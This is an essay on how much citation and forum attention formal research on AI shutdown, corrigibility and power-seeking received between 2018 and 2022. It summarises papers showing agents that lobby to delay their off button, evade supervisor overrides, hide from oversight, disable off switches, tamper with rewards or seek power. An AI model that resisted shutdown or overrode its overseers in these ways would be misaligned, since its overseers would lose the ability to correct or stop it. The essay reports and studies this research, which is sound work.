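# How much attention formal research on AI shutdown and incentives received, 2018–2022, and why

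## The papers and what they set out to prove

The shutdown problem is how to build an artificial agent that does its work without either resisting or seeking being switched off. An agent here is any system that picks actions in pursuit of an objective, such as a chess program, a warehouse robot, or software that recommends videos. Between 2018 and 2022, a small group of researchers, many of them at DeepMind, proved theorems about when an agent gains by avoiding shutdown, influencing the people who oversee it, or gathering power. A common complaint is that hardly anyone noticed this work. To check that, we need to know what the theorems claim, which papers contain them, and what would count as notice.

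### Why an off switch can fail

Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, grants that the designers of a limited system, such as a self-driving car, can put the emergency switch out of reach of its actuators. The problem mainly arises with systems that can build new actuators or take control of existing ones, which Holtman says include any sufficiently advanced agent with an Internet connection.

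Holtman's toy example has an agent running a car factory for 25 time steps. At each step it can build ten petrol cars, ten electric cars, or nine petrol cars while using the spare capacity for political lobbying. A petrol car earns it 2 points and an electric car 1. People are debating petrol cars, and unless the agent interferes they will press a button at the end of step six, after which the agent loses 2 points for each new petrol car. Before the press, a step earns 20 points with petrol cars, 18 with petrol cars and lobbying, and 10 with electric cars. Each step of delay is therefore worth 10 points, while each step of lobbying reduces the agent's earnings by 2. In simulation the agent delayed the press whenever it had any power to do so, and once a single lobbying action could delay it by a step and a half, the press never came. After a press, the agent switched to electric cars. It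 lobbied only because delay earned it more points, not because it had been programmed to dislike the button.

Adjusting the points stops the lobbying only if the balance is exact. If an electric car earns 2 points after the press, the agent loses nothing from the press and stops lobbying. At 2.5 points, it lobbies for an earlier press, which interferes with the people's decision just as much. The designers also have to set the figure before they start the agent, because if people chose it only at the moment of the press, the agent would have a reason to lobby over it.

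### The vocabulary of the theorems

Most of the terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from a numerical reward. Its standard model is the Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state for each action, and a reward for each state (or for each pair of state and action). A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. The worth of a policy is the total reward it can expect to collect,

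J(π) = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …],

where π is the policy, R₀, R₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. An optimal policy is one that no other policy beats on the given reward. Shutdown usually enters the model as a terminal state, a state that no action leads out of.

Theorists like optimal policies because they can be derived from the model alone, without knowing how the agent was trained. But a trained neural network's behaviour depends on its training process and need not be optimal for any reward.

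A causal influence diagram is a picture of a decision problem. Its nodes are variables and its arrows run from causes to effects, with special marks for the agent's decision and the utility it maximises. For example, a system might choose which posts to show a user and score a point for each click. One arrow runs from the posts to the clicks, since people click on what they see. Another path runs from the posts to the user's opinions and then to the clicks, since a user whose opinions have shifted clicks on different things. The system has an instrumental control incentive over the user's opinions because changing them is a means to higher utility. This means that the decision's effect on those opinions, apart from its other effects, changes the utility that an optimal policy can expect. The word "incentive" describes the decision problem and does not imply that the software wants anything.

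### Where the question stood in 2017

The term "corrigible" goes back to *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), a workshop paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The paper calls a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, and sets out five requirements for an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, have no incentive to prevent the press, have no incentive to cause it, build only agents that also obey the button, and otherwise pursue its normal objective. According to Holtman, Soares and colleagues proved that the designs they considered fail the requirement about building other agents, and left the problem open.

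Two other results covered narrower cases. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied learning agents that a supervisor sometimes interrupts. Langlois and Everitt (2021) report in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that Orseau and Armstrong showed that one standard learning algorithm, Q-learning, ignores the interruptions, while another, Sarsa, does so only if modified. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied a robot that is unsure what its human wants. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off. Suppose the robot gives its plan a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 2, and switching off has a value of 0. If the robot waits, a human who knows her own interests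 allows the good plan and stops the bad one, which raises the expected value to 6. The advantage of waiting disappears if the robot is certain of its plan, and shrinks if the human makes mistakes. A later group, in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), worked out the robot's choice for arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error, and found that it depends on five statistics. Nobody yet had a general method for telling from a system's design whether it creates an incentive to interfere with its overseers.

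### The nine counted papers

The sample for judging uptake is nine papers from the years that followed, called the counted papers. Uptake means the use of a result by people other than its authors, as seen in citations, discussion and research plans. The nine are a selection from a larger literature, but they contain its best-known theorems on incentives and power and two attempts to build a corrigible agent.

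Five of the papers use causal influence diagrams. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) showed how to tell from a diagram with a single decision which variables the agent would gain by observing before it acts and which it would gain by setting. The second notion was too broad. A chess program would gain if its opponent resigned immediately, so by the 2019 definition it has an incentive over the resignation, even if it has no way to bring one about. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, including Everitt, 2020) made this criticism and replaced the notion with a control incentive, which covers only what the decision can affect. It also introduced the response incentive, which exists where every optimal policy must react to a variable. A response incentive can be desirable for shutdown, since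 designers would like a system to have an incentive to respond to its off button.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) merged the two earlier papers and gave the control incentive its present name, the instrumental control incentive. Its main theorems prove that a variable passes a simple test on the diagram's arrows exactly when some set of numbers consistent with the diagram would produce the incentive. The test can also guide a redesign. If the recommender is scored on the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original tastes, shifting the user's opinions does not raise its score. The method has limits, most of which the paper acknowledges. Someone has to know the causal structure already, and the test shows whether an incentive is possible but not how strong it is. The test also covers only one agent making one decision, a restriction that researchers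 were still working to lift in *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023).

The remaining two diagram papers apply the method to training. Langlois and Everitt extended the Markov decision process to cases where the agent's action can differ from the one its policy chose, because a supervisor overrode it or a part broke. Methods that search directly for the policy with the highest total reward, such as evolution strategies, then create an incentive for the agent to get around the overrides, for instance by hiding from oversight or disabling an off switch. Q-learning instead converges on the policy that would be optimal if nobody ever interfered. Sarsa can do either, depending on how it is adapted to the new setting. A developer can therefore prevent one kind of resistance through the choice of algorithm, but an agent that ignores overrides also fails to learn to avoid damaging itself.

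In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) studied what they call delicate parts of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, which are easy to manipulate on purpose and hard to write a good reward for. They proposed training the agent only on the effect its actions have on reward by routes that do not pass through the delicate part, and they proved that such an agent has no instrumental control incentive over it. The agent may still disturb the delicate part by accident, so the method is safe only for things that withstand aimless interference.

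All five of these papers take the objective as given and prove what follows from it. The two papers on power-seeking instead prove results that hold across most objectives. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) defined the power of a state, roughly, as the reward an optimal agent could expect from there on, averaged over many possible reward functions. They proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open, and hence to avoid shutdown, which closes off every option. They noted that the proof concerns optimal policies in finite Markov decision processes, but expected the main conclusions to generalise. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) dropped the assumption of optimality and found similar tendencies in any decision procedure if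 changing its settings can redirect it from a smaller set of outcomes to a larger one.

Koen Holtman's two papers both construct agents. The 2019 paper adds a safety layer to an agent's utility function. In the factory example the designers had to find the exact balancing figure in advance, but Holtman took up Armstrong's idea of having the agent calculate it when someone presses the button. He claims to prove that the agent meets all five of the 2015 demands and a sixth that he added, provided that its world contains no forces strong enough to break the safety layer. The demands may be too weak, since in the second version of the paper Holtman points to his later work on an agent that provably satisfies them but is still less corrigible than one would like.

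*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) proposes safety mechanisms for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning hypothetical systems that match or exceed people at general problem solving. The agent builds a second model of the world that deliberately differs from the real world, works out the best action in that model, and performs the same action in reality. If people's later changes to the reward have no effect in the model, manipulating those people is useless there, so the agent has no reason to plan for it. Holtman uses this method to build an emergency stop button, an interlock against runaway self-improvement, and a terminal through which people can revise the agent's reward.

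The table gives the date each paper first became public and where it appeared. AAAI and NeurIPS are large annual conferences on artificial intelligence and machine learning. A preprint is a manuscript that its authors post without waiting for peer review.

| Paper | First posted | Appeared at | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everitt and colleagues, 2019 | February 2019 | preprint | incentives to observe and to intervene |
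| Holtman, 2019 | August 2019 | preprint | a corrigibility layer |
| Turner and colleagues, 2019 | December 2019 | NeurIPS 2021 | power-seeking in optimal policies |
| Carey and colleagues, 2020 | January 2020 | workshop at AAAI 2020 | control and response incentives |
| Everitt and colleagues, 2021 | February 2021 | AAAI 2021 | the merged theory of incentives |
| Langlois and Everitt, 2021 | February 2021 | AAAI 2021 | learning under overrides |
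| Holtman, 2021 | February 2021 | preprint | counterfactual planning |
| Farquhar and colleagues, 2022 | April 2022 | AAAI 2022 | protecting delicate parts of the world |
| Turner and Tadepalli, 2022 | June 2022 | NeurIPS 2022 | power-seeking without optimality |

Two features of the list complicate any count. First, every paper on it has Everitt, Turner or Holtman as an author, so much of the visible activity around these papers is the same few people building on their own work. In the 2021 paper, Everitt and his four co-authors listed six works that had already used causal influence diagrams, as evidence that the method was useful. Four of the six had at least one of those five people as an author, so only the other two count as uptake under the definition above. Second, the 2019, 2020 and 2021 papers on incentives contain successive versions of one theory, and a reader who cites the theory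 may cite any of them. The 2022 cut-off also leaves out direct sequels, such as Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* (2023).

### What "low uptake" can mean

People who say that this work went unnoticed may mean that few people read it in absolute terms. Counting citations, forum comments and mentions in research plans is a rough way to check this. But the claim is weak, because most papers in most fields have few readers, and theorems have fewer than most.

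A stronger claim, that the papers drew less attention than comparable ones, requires a comparison group, and the result depends heavily on which group is chosen. Such comparisons usually use the field-normalised citation rate, which divides a paper's citations by the average for papers of the same field, type and year, so that a value of 1 means an average paper. A paper with 40 citations could correctly be given a score of 4 against theoretical papers that average 10, or 0.5 against conference papers on neural networks that average 80.

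The complaint may also be that the results deserved more attention than they got. No count can settle this, because the answer depends on how valuable one thinks the results are. Someone who thinks theorems about optimal policies have little bearing on trained networks can accept every figure and conclude that the attention was about right, while someone who thinks the shutdown problem will decide whether people keep control of advanced AI can call a paper neglected even if it has four times the average citations.

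### What an explanation has to predict

If uptake was low in one of these senses, a good explanation must predict when, for which papers, and among whom, because a cause that fits any pattern of attention doesn't explain the actual one. Four explanations come up most often, and they predict different patterns.

The mathematics was difficult from the start, so if that difficulty caused the lack of attention, attention should have been low from the start too. It should also have been lowest for the papers with the heaviest proofs and among readers without the training to follow them. Holtman made a similar distinction when he remarked that technical work on safety can sometimes advance on mathematics that only a handful of specialists can follow, while policy work typically needs more accessible language. If the cause was instead doubt about the assumption of optimal policies, that doubt should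 have reduced attention to Turner's 2019 paper more than to the 2022 sequel, which dropped the assumption, and it should have been strongest among people who train networks for a living.

If the rise of language models drew attention away from this research, attention to all nine papers should have fallen, or failed to grow, as researchers moved to the new systems. The fall should be steepest among the researchers who moved.

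MIRI decided in 2018 to stop publishing by default, before the first counted paper appeared, so the decision cannot explain any later drop unless its effects built up slowly. MIRI's name is on the 2015 paper that posed the problem, but none of the nine counted papers lists MIRI as an author's affiliation. If the decision affected them, it did so indirectly, by removing readers, critics and follow-up work, and the loss should appear mainly among researchers close to MIRI.

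## Counting citations to the papers

Citation counts for these papers can give opposite impressions of their uptake, depending on the source. *Agent Incentives*, the 2021 paper that merged the theory of incentives, has 2 citations in OpenAlex, a free index of scholarly works, and 54 on a site that aggregates data about papers. The OpenAlex record, last updated in April 2026, dates both citations to 2021 and gives a field-normalised citation rate of 0.25, a quarter of the average for comparable papers. Judged by that record alone, the field ignored the paper, while the figure of 54 suggests that it was cited well above average.

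A defensible estimate of the attention these papers received requires choosing a citation index, merging the versions of each paper, excluding self-citations, correcting for age and field, choosing papers for comparison, and reading the citing works to see how they use the papers' results.

### Choosing an index

According to its help pages, the index OpenAlex copies a new work's reference list from a source such as Crossref, the registry where publishers record their articles, and can also extract references from the PDF if the work is free to read. It then tries to match each reference to a work already in the index, first by DOI (a permanent identifier for a document) and otherwise by less reliable details. OpenAlex misses a citation if the cited work is not in the index, if the publisher deposited no reference list, or if the reference has no DOI and the other details fail to match.

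These losses add up. *OpenAlex* (2025), a study of the index's strengths and weaknesses, found that 64 per cent of the records in the index's standard version, or 173.5 million, had no references, although some of those documents presumably never had any. The study also reports a comparison of 16.8 million recent publications found in both OpenAlex and the two main commercial indexes, Web of Science and Scopus. OpenAlex held 586 million references for them, Web of Science 725 million and Scopus 727 million, or about 35 references per publication in OpenAlex and 43 in each of the other two. One reason for the gap is that the commercial indexes keep references to documents they do not hold, while OpenAlex discards them.

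A shortfall of a fifth cannot explain a count of 2 citations instead of 54, so something more specific must have gone wrong with the record for *Agent Incentives*. The record is certainly incomplete, because it has no citation later than 2021, and *Path-Specific Objectives*, from 2022, takes its central concept, the instrumental control incentive, from *Agent Incentives*. Other records have had similar errors. Nathan (2026), in *Issue Report*, complained on OpenAlex's user forum that the index had classed a journal article as a preprint and showed far fewer citations for it than Google Scholar (27), Scopus (23) or Crossref (23).

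According to OpenAlex's documentation, the date on a record changes whenever anything in the record does, so an update in April 2026 does not mean that the citations were complete then. The index's overhaul did not solve the problem either. OpenAlex (2025) announced Walden, a rewrite of its whole system that added 190 million works and was meant to improve references. It went live in November 2025, but users soon reported faults, and *Walden*, an analysis of the changes, lists three further rounds of updates in January and February 2026.

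Totals for an author can be just as unstable. Tom Everitt co-wrote all five of the diagram papers. In April 2025, his profile on Rankless, a site that draws on OpenAlex data, listed 16 papers and 135 "indexed" citations. By March 2026 it listed 10 papers and 27 indexed citations, alongside a total of 763 citations for 67 papers. Rankless counts a citation as indexed only if the citing paper has itself been cited, which explains part of the gap between 27 and 763 but not the fall from 135. That fall must come from a change in the data or in the site's method.

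Citation counts can differ substantially between indexes even without an obvious error, as another of Everitt's papers shows. *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams to study when an agent has reason to interfere with its own reward signal. It is not one of the nine counted papers, but it comes from the same research programme. Scopus listed 50 citations to it in April 2026, while Crossref listed 30. The Scopus figure is nearly twice the total Rankless lists for Everitt's whole profile.

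| What someone counted | Where | Citations |
|---|---|---|
| *Agent Incentives* | OpenAlex, April 2026 | 2 |
| *Agent Incentives* | aggregator site | 54 |
| *Reward tampering* | Scopus, April 2026 | 50 |
| *Reward tampering* | Crossref | 30 |
| Everitt's papers, "indexed" citations | Rankless, April 2025 | 135 |
| Everitt's papers, "indexed" citations | Rankless, March 2026 | 27 |
| Everitt's papers, all citations | Rankless, March 2026 | 763 |

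*OpenAlex* cites work by Thelwall and Jiang (2025) which concluded that the OpenAlex index is suitable for citation analysis in most fields. The index can still have a badly wrong record for one paper, because such errors can have little effect on an average over thousands of papers. A sample of nine is too small for that, so ranking the nine counted papers by their OpenAlex figures would partly reflect how accurate their records are.

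The missing citations are also unevenly distributed. *Widespread reference missingness disparities in open scholarly metadata* found that OpenAlex more often lacks references for articles from less prestigious institutions, lower-impact journals and poorer countries. Among articles from the Global South that fall below the median on both prestige and journal impact, 57 per cent had no references listed. If the same holds in AI safety, OpenAlex is more likely to record a citation from DeepMind or Oxford than one from a student at a little-known university. It would then undercount citations by outsiders in particular and overstate the share that are self-citations.

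With so few papers, it is practical to collect the citing works from two or more indexes, remove duplicates, and count the rest. Google Scholar should be one of the indexes because it covers theses and preprints that the commercial ones often leave out, though it also includes duplicates and documents of doubtful status. Every figure needs the name of its index and the date it was retrieved.

### Merging the versions

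Machine learning researchers usually post a preprint before publication, and many keep citing the preprint after the final version appears. A preprint on arXiv, the server most of them use, has its own DOI, and a conference or journal may issue another for the published paper. An index that treats the two as separate works splits the citations between them. OpenAlex is designed to keep all versions in a single record, but a search by title may still find separate ones.

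A paper's title can also change between versions. Turner's 2019 paper first appeared as *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*, with Turner as its only author. The version published at NeurIPS in 2021 had five authors and the present title, and the preprint reached its tenth version in January 2023. If a reference cites the first version without a DOI, its title and author list differ from those of the published paper, so software that matches on those details can easily miss it.

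The three versions of Everitt's theory raise a different problem, because each is a separate work. Carey and colleagues were still revising the 2020 preprint in June 2025, four years after *Agent Incentives* had incorporated it. Adding the citation counts of all three would count a work three times if it cites all of them. The number of works that cite at least one of the three is a better measure of the theory's uptake. The separate counts are still useful for measuring uptake of a particular paper, such as the one that introduced response incentives.

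### Setting aside self-citations

Uptake excludes authors' use of their own results, so a citing work does not count if it shares an author with the cited one. This rule removes the 2022 paper *Path-Specific Objectives* from the tally for *Agent Incentives*, because Carey and Everitt wrote both. The 2022 paper shows that the OpenAlex record is incomplete, but not that anyone outside the group used the theory.

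A stricter rule also excludes citations by close collaborators. According to FHI, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Carey and Everitt founded a working group on causal models of incentives in late 2020, with other members from Oxford and the University of Toronto. If one of those members cites the theory in a paper without Carey or Everitt as a co-author, the citation counts under the first rule but not the second. It is best to report both figures, since neither rule is obviously right. People learn a method by working with its inventors, so excluding all collaborators' citations would hide one of the normal ways ideas spread.

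The group also has to be defined separately for each paper. Victoria Krakovna co-wrote *Reward tampering* with Everitt, so the stricter rule could exclude her from a count for his diagram papers. She did not co-write either power-seeking paper, and her later work on power-seeking counts as uptake of Turner's theorems under the first rule.

### Correcting for age and field

According to OpenAlex's documentation, the field-normalised rate counts only citations from the year of publication and the three years after it, for both the paper and the average it is compared with. For *Agent Incentives*, the window is 2021 to 2024. Both of its citations fall within it, so its rate of 0.25 implies that the average comparable paper received about 8 (2 ÷ 0.25).

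That figure of 8 is the number of citations the paper needed to be average. If the aggregator's count of 54 is right, only 8 of those citations have to date from before 2025 for the rate to reach 1. The two numbers come from different sources, and OpenAlex, the source of the 8, misses some references. If it undercounts citations to comparable papers by the same proportion as it undercounts references in general, the true average is about 10 (8 × 725 ÷ 586), and the paper would still need only about 10 of the 54 to date from before 2025.

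Self-citations make the count harder to interpret. If half of the 54 citations fall in the window and two-thirds of those came from the authors, only nine came from other people. The two-thirds is based on the 2021 paper, which lists six applications, four of them by the authors themselves. That share is probably too high for citations in general, since people know their own applications best.

| Citations to *Agent Incentives* that count | Number | Rate if the average is 8 | Rate if the average is 10 |
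|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAlex record | 2 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| All 54 from the aggregator | 54 | 6.8 | 5.4 |
| Half of the 54, as an assumed share in the window | 27 | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| The same, less two-thirds as assumed self-citations | 9 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

The last row is deliberately unfavorable to the paper, because it excludes self-citations from this paper's count but not from the counts that make up the average. Even so, the paper comes out roughly average. The second row is too favorable, because it includes citations from after the window. Depending on the row, the paper was ignored, cited about as often as average, or cited several times as often, but the only row that suggests it was ignored is based on a record known to be incomplete.

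Three further choices affect the rate, the first of which is the publication year. Of the nine papers, only Turner's 2019 paper has a preprint and a final version from different years, so its window is 2019 to 2022 or 2021 to 2024, depending on which date the index uses. The later window includes the surge of interest in AI after ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, which raises both the paper's citations and the average they are compared with.

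The type matters because an index that wrongly files an article as a preprint, as in Nathan's complaint, will also compare it with preprints. Citation habits also differ by field. *Reward tampering* appeared in *Synthese*, a philosophy journal, so a ranking that sorts papers by journal would compare it with philosophy papers, where 50 citations rank a paper much higher than in machine learning.

A paper can have a correct rate below 1 and still be cited more than most, because a few papers in any field collect so many citations that they pull the average far above what a typical paper gets. OpenAlex therefore also publishes a percentile, which ranks a paper among comparable papers and shows more directly whether most of them did better.

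### Choosing papers to compare with

A field average still mixes papers on every subject, while complaints about neglect are usually about AI safety in particular. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks research on new technologies, has published two averages for AI safety articles. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, which covers about 30,000 articles from 2017 to 2022, reports 33 citations per AI safety article, compared with 16 for AI articles in general. *Still a drop in the bucket*, which covers about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023, reports 28 compared with 16.

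If its count is 54 citations, *Agent Incentives* has nearly twice the newer average for AI safety and more than three times the newer average for AI. If its count is 2, it has a fourteenth of the AI safety average and an eighth of the AI average. But the averages are a weak baseline, for two reasons.

The Observatory does not correct these figures for age. The average for safety probably fell from 33 to 28 because output jumped in 2023 and the new articles had had little time to gather citations. A 2021 paper counted in 2026 has had more time to gather them than most of the articles in the average, so a count above 28 is less impressive than it seems.

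The definition of safety is also very broad. ETO trained a classifier to pick out the articles, warns that it produces some false positives, and calls all its numbers estimates. Prominent research clusters in the earlier data included data poisoning, algorithmic fairness and explainable machine learning. These are large subjects with many readers outside the small community that worries about shutdown, so an average that includes them is a poor guide to how many citations to expect for a theorem on off switches.

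Lists of the most-cited safety papers have the same weakness. The volunteers who built a bibliographic database of research on transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society on a vast scale, ranked its entries by citations for each year from 2016 to 2020. They warned against treating the ranking as a measure of importance, since citation counts at best measure how much people discussed a paper. They also noted that the top places depend on which papers count as part of the subject, because papers at its edge, such as those on self-driving cars, have wider audiences and can dominate the ranking.

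Their first edition included AugMix, a method for making image classifiers more robust that had DeepMind co-authors. It left out another paper from the same year by the same first author, Dan Hendrycks, which had no DeepMind co-authors but about four times the citations, enough to top the 2019 list by a wide margin. The compilers had concentrated on organisations with a declared interest in safety and had no good way to track unaffiliated researchers. This matters for Holtman, who worked independently.

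Comparing the counted papers with a few individual papers, each chosen to differ from them in a known way, is more informative. The three shutdown papers of 2015 to 2017 (*Corrigibility*, Orseau and Armstrong's work on interruption, and *The Off-Switch Game*) are on the same subject but came earlier. If they drew far more citations in their first four years than the counted papers did in theirs, the subject could not have been the obstacle to citation.

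Comparing citation counts from different periods requires care. OpenAlex's yearly breakdown covers only the last ten years, so in 2026 it no longer reaches back to 2015, and one has to date the earliest citing works individually. There were also far fewer papers then that could cite the work. ETO estimates that research output on AI safety grew by 312 per cent, or about fourfold, between 2018 and 2023. Equal counts in 2015–2018 and 2021–2024 would therefore mean that the older paper reached a larger share of the field.

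*Risks from Learned Optimization*, by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), is the natural comparison for judging whether mathematical difficulty reduced citations. It argues that training might produce a network that is itself an optimiser, with a different goal from the one its designers trained it on. It comes from much the same community and year as the first counted papers, but has almost no mathematics. If it had many more citations than Everitt's 2019 paper, that would fit the view that proofs put readers off. It would not prove that view, because the paper is also about trained networks rather than ideal agents. Many people read the argument as a series of forum posts, so a count has to include works that cite the posts.

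In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model to write summaries that people preferred, using a method that later became standard for chatbots. The paper has thousands of citations, so 54 is tiny by comparison. But people who train or study chatbots cite it, and most of them have no interest in shutdown. The comparison shows that a paper by safety researchers could reach a very large audience if it offered engineers something to use, but not that the theorems were cited less than theorems usually are.

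Against an average paper in its field, then, *Agent Incentives* did at least respectably, and against the most successful empirical work it barely registers.

### Reading the citing papers

Two papers with 54 citations each can differ greatly in how much later research uses them. One may appear only in lists of related work, while the other supplies a definition or theorem that a dozen later papers need. The only way to tell is to open the citing works, which takes a few days at most for counts of this size.

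A simple test is to ask what the later paper would lose without the citation. If it would lose only a sentence of background, the citation is a passing mention, but if it would lose a step in a proof, a definition or the question it sets out to answer, it builds on the earlier result. Citations that criticise a result belong in a separate category, because a paper that many researchers criticise has still received attention.

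*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) clearly builds on earlier theorems, such as Turner's about most reward functions. Krakovna and Kramar ask whether power-seeking incentives still arise once an agent has been trained, a question that makes sense only in light of those theorems. They conclude that such incentives can be likely in trained agents and can help to predict undesirable behaviour in new situations.

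A single paper can also contain both kinds of citation. One example is Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, from a workshop at the AAAI conference in January 2026. Its introduction has one sentence on causal influence diagram work, in which Nayebi credits the work with formalising shutdown incentives but objects that its practical use is limited because it assumes an explicit baseline for what humans value. By the test above, that sentence is a passing mention.

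Later in the paper, Nayebi relies on a theorem from *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt's 2023 sequel. Under this theorem, people are no worse off on average if three conditions hold: the system stops when told to, the human tells it to stop whenever continuing looks worse than stopping, and stopping immediately would do no harm on average. Nayebi proves that the proposed agent meets the first condition, assumes the other two, and uses the theorem to reach the conclusion, so the proof would fail without it.

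This is real uptake by an outsider, but none of it counts toward the nine papers, because *Human Control* appeared after the cut-off. Nayebi also adapts Turner's penalty for actions that close off options, which comes from a different line of work from Turner's theorems on power-seeking. Searching by author name would wrongly credit both to the counted papers.

Nayebi claims the first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game, and restates the five demands of 2015 as the standard to meet. Holtman claimed in a 2019 paper to meet the same five demands in a different setting, but the survey of earlier proposals in Nayebi's introduction does not name that paper. A citation index lists only the works that cite a paper, so finding omissions like this one requires searching for work on the same problem and checking which papers it leaves out.

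## Measuring discussion on the forums

Much of the argument about shutdown and corrigibility takes place on two linked websites, where a paper can draw a long discussion without being cited. LessWrong is a public forum whose members have debated the risks of AI for many years. The same team runs the Alignment Forum, a smaller site for specialists. Only approved members can post there, and their posts also appear on LessWrong. Both sites show a score and a comment count for every post, and these figures are easy to collect but can easily be misread.

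### What the scores record

Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the votes add up to a score called karma. Members also earn karma from the votes on everything they write. Votes from members with high karma count for more than votes from newcomers, and any member can cast a strong vote, which counts for more than an ordinary one. If three established members each cast a strong upvote worth 8 points, a post gains as much karma as it would from 24 newcomers casting ordinary upvotes. A handful of senior members can therefore decide the score of a technical post with few readers.

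Scores from different years are hard to compare because the number of voters has grown, especially since ChatGPT's release. The forums also don't show when people voted. A score read in 2026 includes votes from years after the post went up, perhaps because its author had since become well known or a later post linked to it. Only dated archive copies of the page show when the points arrived.

When a post appears on more than one forum, each site records its points separately. In July 2023 the organisers of a research contest, AI Alignment Awards, announced its winners on LessWrong and on the Effective Altruism Forum, a sister site for people interested in doing good effectively. The LessWrong copy has 115 points and the other has 50. A summary of seven months of discussion about AI safety, posted on both sites in March 2023, has 25 points on LessWrong and 90 on the Effective Altruism Forum.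 Counting points on only one site could make either post look much less popular than it was.

The number of comments does not measure what people discussed. The post that launched the contest drew about twenty comments, and roughly half of them concern the rules, entry format and whether the judges had enough standing in machine learning. Most of the others debate Koen Holtman's claim that researchers had already largely solved one of the contest's two problems, and Holtman wrote about half of the comments in that debate.

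An author's following also affects how much attention a post gets, since members see new posts by people they follow and are more likely to open a post by someone they know of. Holtman's profile shows 542 karma for everything he has written on the site. One post by Alex Turner about one of his power-seeking papers has 172 points, nearly a third of that total.

LessWrong also runs a yearly Review, in which members vote on posts at least a year old. The site displays the top fifty or so prominently. In an automated comment under the AI Alignment Awards results, the site's staff said they hoped the Review judges lasting value better than karma does. Review votes are probably a better measure than karma for theorems, which people may take years to use, but they cover only a small share of posts.

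### The scores of the posts

LessWrong's *Power Seeking (AI)* list, which collects posts that members have tagged with that subject, is a convenient sample. In May 2026 it held 28 posts, with a median of 28.5 points and 3 comments. Of the nine counted papers, only Turner and Tadepalli's 2022 paper on retargetable decision-makers has an announcement on the list, partly because posts on corrigibility or influence diagrams usually carry other tags. But the list is incomplete even on its own subject, since its earliest post dates from July 2020, seven months after Turner's first power-seeking paper. A full count would require searching both forums for each paper's title and authors.

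The list includes four posts by Turner on power-seeking, one by Krakovna and Kramar about their paper on trained agents, and one in which members of the diagram group explained incentives from a causal point of view. It includes none of Holtman's posts. His best-known post, *Disentangling Corrigibility: 2015–2021*, surveys the many meanings people had given "corrigibility" and links to his own proofs. It is the closest thing to an announcement for which figures are available, and those figures, 22 karma and 20 comments, are second-hand.

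| Post | Date | Karma | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turner, generalising the power-seeking theorems | July 2020 | 41 | 6 |
| Holtman, *Disentangling Corrigibility* | February 2021 | 22 | 20 |
| Turner, retargetable decision-makers | February 2023 | 172 | 10 |
| Krakovna and Kramar, trained agents | February 2023 | 56 | 22 |
| Diagram group, incentives from a causal perspective | July 2023 | 27 | 0 |
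| Turner, intrinsic power-seeking | November 2024 | 40 | 5 |
| Turner, instrumental convergence and AI psychology | January 2026 | 67 | 7 |
| Median of the 28 tagged posts | | 28.5 | 3 |

Turner's announcement has 172 points, six times the median score. He posted it eight months after the paper first appeared, so anyone who measured attention from the date of the paper would find nothing on the list for those months and then a burst. The announcement also came at a favourable time. Two other tagged posts date from the same month. Krakovna and Kramar's, posted ten days later, has a third of Turner's points but the most comments of the three, more than twice as many as Turner's. The other, an essay relating power-seeking to a theory from neuroscience, has 23 points and 10 comments.

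The diagram group's post drew the least discussion. It has 27 points, close to the median, but no comments. The contest results, posted on the same site three days later, reached 115 points, though a list of prizewinners interests more people than an explanation of a formal method. Even so, a post with no comments has probably had few careful readers. The post dates from 2023, so it is weak evidence of how readers received the group's counted papers between 2019 and 2022.

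### Whether attention was uneven

Turner's announcement has nearly eight times as many points as Holtman's post, which has 22. Turner's other three posts have 40, 41 and 67 points, two to three times as many as Holtman's. Even this smaller gap partly reflects the year, because two of those three posts date from 2024 and 2026. The four tagged posts from 2021, when Holtman published his survey, range from 11 to 80 points. With Holtman's post added, it would rank third of the five, just above an issue of Rohin Shah's newsletter about the case for risk from power-seeking AI, which has 21 points.

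Holtman's post, however, has twice as many comments as Turner's most popular one. High karma with few comments usually means that many people approved of a post and had little to add, while low karma with many comments suggests a dispute among a few. Part of the thread under Holtman's post was about who coined the word "corrigibility". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, thought he had, but accepted that it was Robert Miles after seeing a message from 2014. The rest was largely an argument about Holtman's 2019 paper, including several long replies from Holtman.

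Another sign of unevenness is that people outside Turner's group wrote posts building on his results. In October 2022 Edouard Harris released POWERplay, software tools for studying power-seeking, and in January 2023 a member called jacek recast the theorem that optimal policies tend to seek power in more abstract mathematics. The posts drew little attention, with 29 and 31 points and three comments in total, but they are uptake in the strict sense, and citation indexes can miss work of this kind.

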